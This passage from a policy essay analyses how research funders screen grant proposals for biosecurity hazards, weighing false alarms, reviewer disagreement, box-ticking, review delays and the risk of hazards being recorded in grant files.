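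The main weakness of this arrangement is that nobody looks again at a hazardous proposal that passes the quick screen, whereas an expert can correct a false alarm. The quick screen should therefore flag proposals more readily than the expert does. The next table compares the screen above with a stricter one that flags 95% of hazardous proposals and 20% of harmless ones, with the same expert review for both.

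| Result for 1,000 proposals, 5 of them hazardous | Original quick screen | More suspicious quick screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless proposals sent to an expert** | 50 | 199 |
| **Staff and expert time** | About 700 hours | About 2,200 hours |
| **Hazardous proposals stopped, on average** | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| **Harmless proposals wrongly stopped** | 5 | 20 |

The stricter screen takes about 1,500 more hours and stops 0.7 more hazardous proposals on average, or one for every 2,200 extra hours. That is about a year's work for one person, which seems worthwhile if the project could start a pandemic but excessive if it could cause only minor harm. The stricter screen also stops 15 more harmless projects. A funder could reduce that number by asking experts to suggest conditions before they recommend refusal.

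The real share of hazardous proposals is unknown. Only three or four proposals reached the departmental group that reviewed American pandemic pathogen research under P3CO, but auditors could not tell whether others should have been sent there. If 1 proposal in 1,000 were hazardous, fewer than 2% of the proposals the original screen flagged would be hazardous.

At the original rates, a foundation that receives 50 proposals a year would see one true alarm every five years and about 12 false ones in between, so its staff could easily learn to dismiss flags. Several small foundations could avoid this by sharing an expert, who would see more true cases and remember what they looked like.

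### How far reviewers agree

These calculations assume an expert has a fixed error rate, but two experts may disagree about the same proposal. Neither NTI nor Atanda and colleagues report how often independent reviewers using their questions reach the same decision. The RAND toolkit includes a check for "concordance", but it compares a research team's answers at the start and end of a project, so a team that was wrong both times would pass.

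RAND's scoring can also hide disagreement. The research team scores four questions about likelihood from 1 to 5 and averages the scores, then a further step produces the score for the risk grid. One researcher might answer 5, 1, 1 and 1 because a single route to misuse looks almost certain. A colleague might answer 2 to all four because nothing looks very likely. Both averages are 2, although only the first researcher has seen something alarming. A funder should read the individual answers before the average.

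The American advisory board's 12 to 6 vote on publishing Fouchier's bird flu paper gives some idea of how much experts disagree. Two members picked at random would have agreed only 53% of the time, close to the minimum of 47% that an even split would have produced. The members had read the same paper and discussed it together, which would normally bring opinions closer.

The vote was on whether to publish one unusually contentious paper, not whether to fund the work, so we can't tell from it how reviewers would differ over ordinary proposals. Disagreement also has some value, because if six of 18 specialists think a paper is too dangerous to publish, a funder has good reason to look for a safer way to do the research, even if the majority is right.

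Because few proposals are hazardous, reviewers could agree on most of them even if they were guessing. Two reviewers who each flagged 5% of proposals at random would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²), because both would let most proposals through. But when one of them flagged a proposal, the other would flag it only 5% of the time. A funder studying reviewer agreement should therefore check how often reviewers flag the same proposals.

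A funder also cannot learn much from its own record. If it received five hazardous proposals, a screen that catches only half of such proposals on average would still catch at least four of them about 19% of the time. The funder also may not find out which proposals were hazardous, because it never sees what the refused ones would have produced.

*Best practices for assessment and management of dual-use infohazards*, a project idea posted online, suggests paying for studies that ask experts to estimate information risks, and for training to help grantmakers handle them. Such a study could give 20 reviewers the same old proposals and give a checklist to half of the reviewers. Using well-known historical cases would avoid inventing new hazards for the test. The results would show whether a checklist helps reviewers find more hazards, makes them agree more, or only slows them down.

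The iGEM competition would be another good place to look for evidence, because its organisers see many synthetic biology projects and use a standard safety form. NTI recommended iGEM's form as a model for funders in 2018 but gave no figures on how often the form had revealed a hazard. It would help to know how often the organisers disagreed with a team's own answers, and how often a team changed its project as a result.

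But success at iGEM might not carry over to research grants, because a scientist who reports a hazard may lose the money that pays a laboratory's salaries, while a student team can redesign its project without risking anyone's job. The British funders' question is a closer comparison, but they don't appear to have published figures on the answers either, so the case for screening still depends more on reasoning about particular proposals than on measured results.

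### Box-ticking

Applicants soon learn which answers get them through a form, and tired reviewers learn to accept those answers. The RAND toolkit is vulnerable to both problems, since answering "no" at the start is the quickest way through it. Atanda and colleagues also expect the final assessment to take less time because researchers can copy over their earlier answers. But the final assessment is supposed to find hazards that nobody expected at the start, and researchers who copy their answers could easily miss them.

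On its blog, NTI presents its guidance as usable without biosecurity expertise, but in the attached disclaimer it warns that the framework does not replace specialised expertise and tells users not to rely on it alone for critical decisions. The disclaimer is the better advice. A non-expert can run the quick screen, but someone who understands the science should decide what to do about a flag.

Screens would work better if they asked questions that require thought. An applicant can answer "Have you considered the risk of misuse?" with a simple "yes". It takes more thought to answer "What is the safest experiment that would answer part of your question, and what would you lose by doing it instead?", and a specialist can tell from the answer whether the applicant has thought about it. Reviewers should also have to give a reason for approving a flagged proposal, since otherwise approving it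 is less work than questioning it.

Random audits would probably miss a rare hazard. In the invented example, one of the 946 proposals that passed is hazardous, so a funder that rechecked 100 of them would have about an 11% chance of including it. But the audit would also show how often applicants answered carelessly, which is useful because careless answers are far more common than hidden hazards.

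Penalties can discourage honesty as well as carelessness, so a researcher who reports a hazard late should not fare worse than one who never reports it. Atanda and colleagues describe a proposal by Snyder and others for a "just culture", in which an independent authority would give researchers technical help and let them report incidents without punishment, while keeping stronger measures for more serious cases. This seems better suited to difficult judgements than treating every mistake as misconduct.

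Even with these changes, some people will fill in the checklist without much thought. It would still be useful if it led a few reviewers to consider something they usually forget, such as how another government might interpret the project. It would do harm if a funder treated a completed form as a substitute for thinking, so the most senior person involved should see the reviewers' disagreements as well as the score.

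### Delay to useful research

Screening forms take little time to fill in. Even the longer of RAND's two forms usually takes only about an hour, according to Atanda and colleagues. If 1,000 applicants each spent half an hour on the shorter one, they would spend 500 hours in total, which is substantial but small compared with the time they spent writing their proposals.

Waiting is a much larger burden. In the original example, the quick screen sends 50 harmless proposals to an expert. If each then waited 90 days, the American policy's target for its new review panel, their combined delay would be about 12 years (50 × 90 ÷ 365). Some of those projects might be vaccines or treatments, and a few might be urgent.

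Slow reviews can also undermine screening. Atanda and colleagues blame the slow pace and secrecy of American reviews for how few biosecurity projects have gone through them. If researchers expect to hear nothing for a year, they have a strong reason to describe their work in a way that avoids review, and programme officers who sympathise with them have a reason not to object.

The funder controls part of the delay. It can set a deadline for the review, hire reviewers before the call closes, and prepare the grant agreement during the review. It can also release money for the harmless parts of a project, such as testing patients for past infection, while an expert considers the rest. If the review misses its deadline, the proposal should go to a more senior official, because approving it automatically would give the most difficult proposals the least scrutiny.

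Emergencies need a separate procedure. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2024, would extend oversight to research without federal funding and provide a faster review for high-risk research during an emergency, according to Atanda and colleagues. A private funder could similarly keep two or three experts on call. They would need to know the funder's rules beforehand so that they don't have to debate what counts as hazardous during an outbreak.

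Some delay will remain, and for a few projects it will lead to deaths. This is a good reason to keep the quick screen short and not to give every proposal a full review. It is a weaker reason to drop screening altogether, because in the example 946 of the 1,000 applicants would wait only ten minutes longer.

### Forms that make applicants write hazards down

A screen can create the hazard it is supposed to prevent. Researchers who suspect a hazard describe it on RAND's first form, expand on it on the second, then complete both again at the end of the project, so a single hazard could appear in four documents. Atanda and colleagues also suggest that institutions keep logs of the projects they assess and the reasons for each decision. Such a log would help a funder be consistent, but a detailed one would be especially useful to anyone who wanted to misuse the research.

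Published papers are probably still more dangerous than grant files, because far more people can read them. Atanda and colleagues recount that al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which never produced a working weapon, relied on the open scientific literature. But grant files may include unpublished ideas, which experts will already have sorted by how alarming they are. An employee could leak the files, or a hacker could steal them. A public funder may also have to answer information requests from journalists and campaigners.

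The funder can avoid most of this by keeping the details off the application form. Applicants only have to tick whether a concern involves an accident, misuse of the results or a foreign government's reaction. The 946 applicants whose proposals pass the quick screen then don't have to write down anything hazardous. An expert calls or meets the others and records a decision in general terms, such as "fund, but review the methods section before publication".

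This leaves less evidence for anyone checking the decision later. An applicant who believes a refusal was unfair cannot challenge reasons that nobody recorded, and a new programme officer cannot learn from them. For the few hardest cases, the funder could therefore keep one full account outside its grants database, limit who can read it and set a date for deleting it. A second expert could read the account before that date and report whether the decision was reasonable, without repeating the details.
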